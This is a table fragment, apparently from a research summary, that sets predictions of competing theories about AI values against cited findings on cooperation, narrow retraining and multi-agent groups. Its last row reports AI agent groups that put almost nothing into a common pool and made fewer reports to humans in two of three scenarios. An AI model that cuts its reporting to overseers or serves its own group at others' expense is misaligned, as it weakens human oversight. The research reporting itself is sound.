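| Models from different developers | Their values become alike | Their values differ | Their values become alike if they face the same competition | Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, according to Affonso |
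| Narrow retraining | Capable systems keep or regain good values | Values change and ability stays | The change lasts only if it helps the system to spread | Values can change broadly but unevenly, according to Zhang and colleagues; ability needs measuring alongside |
| Competing populations | No clear prediction | The result depends on the starting values and the rewards | Cooperation spreads and takes in outsiders | Cooperation often spread among players who met repeatedly, according to Zúñiga Bolívar, but selfishness won in large anonymous groups, according to Willis and colleagues |
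| Groups that learn to work together | They extend their concern to everyone | They serve whatever the training rewarded | They extend their cooperation to outsiders | At most 1% of tokens went to the common pool, and reports to humans fell in two of three scenarios, according to Zarov and colleagues |
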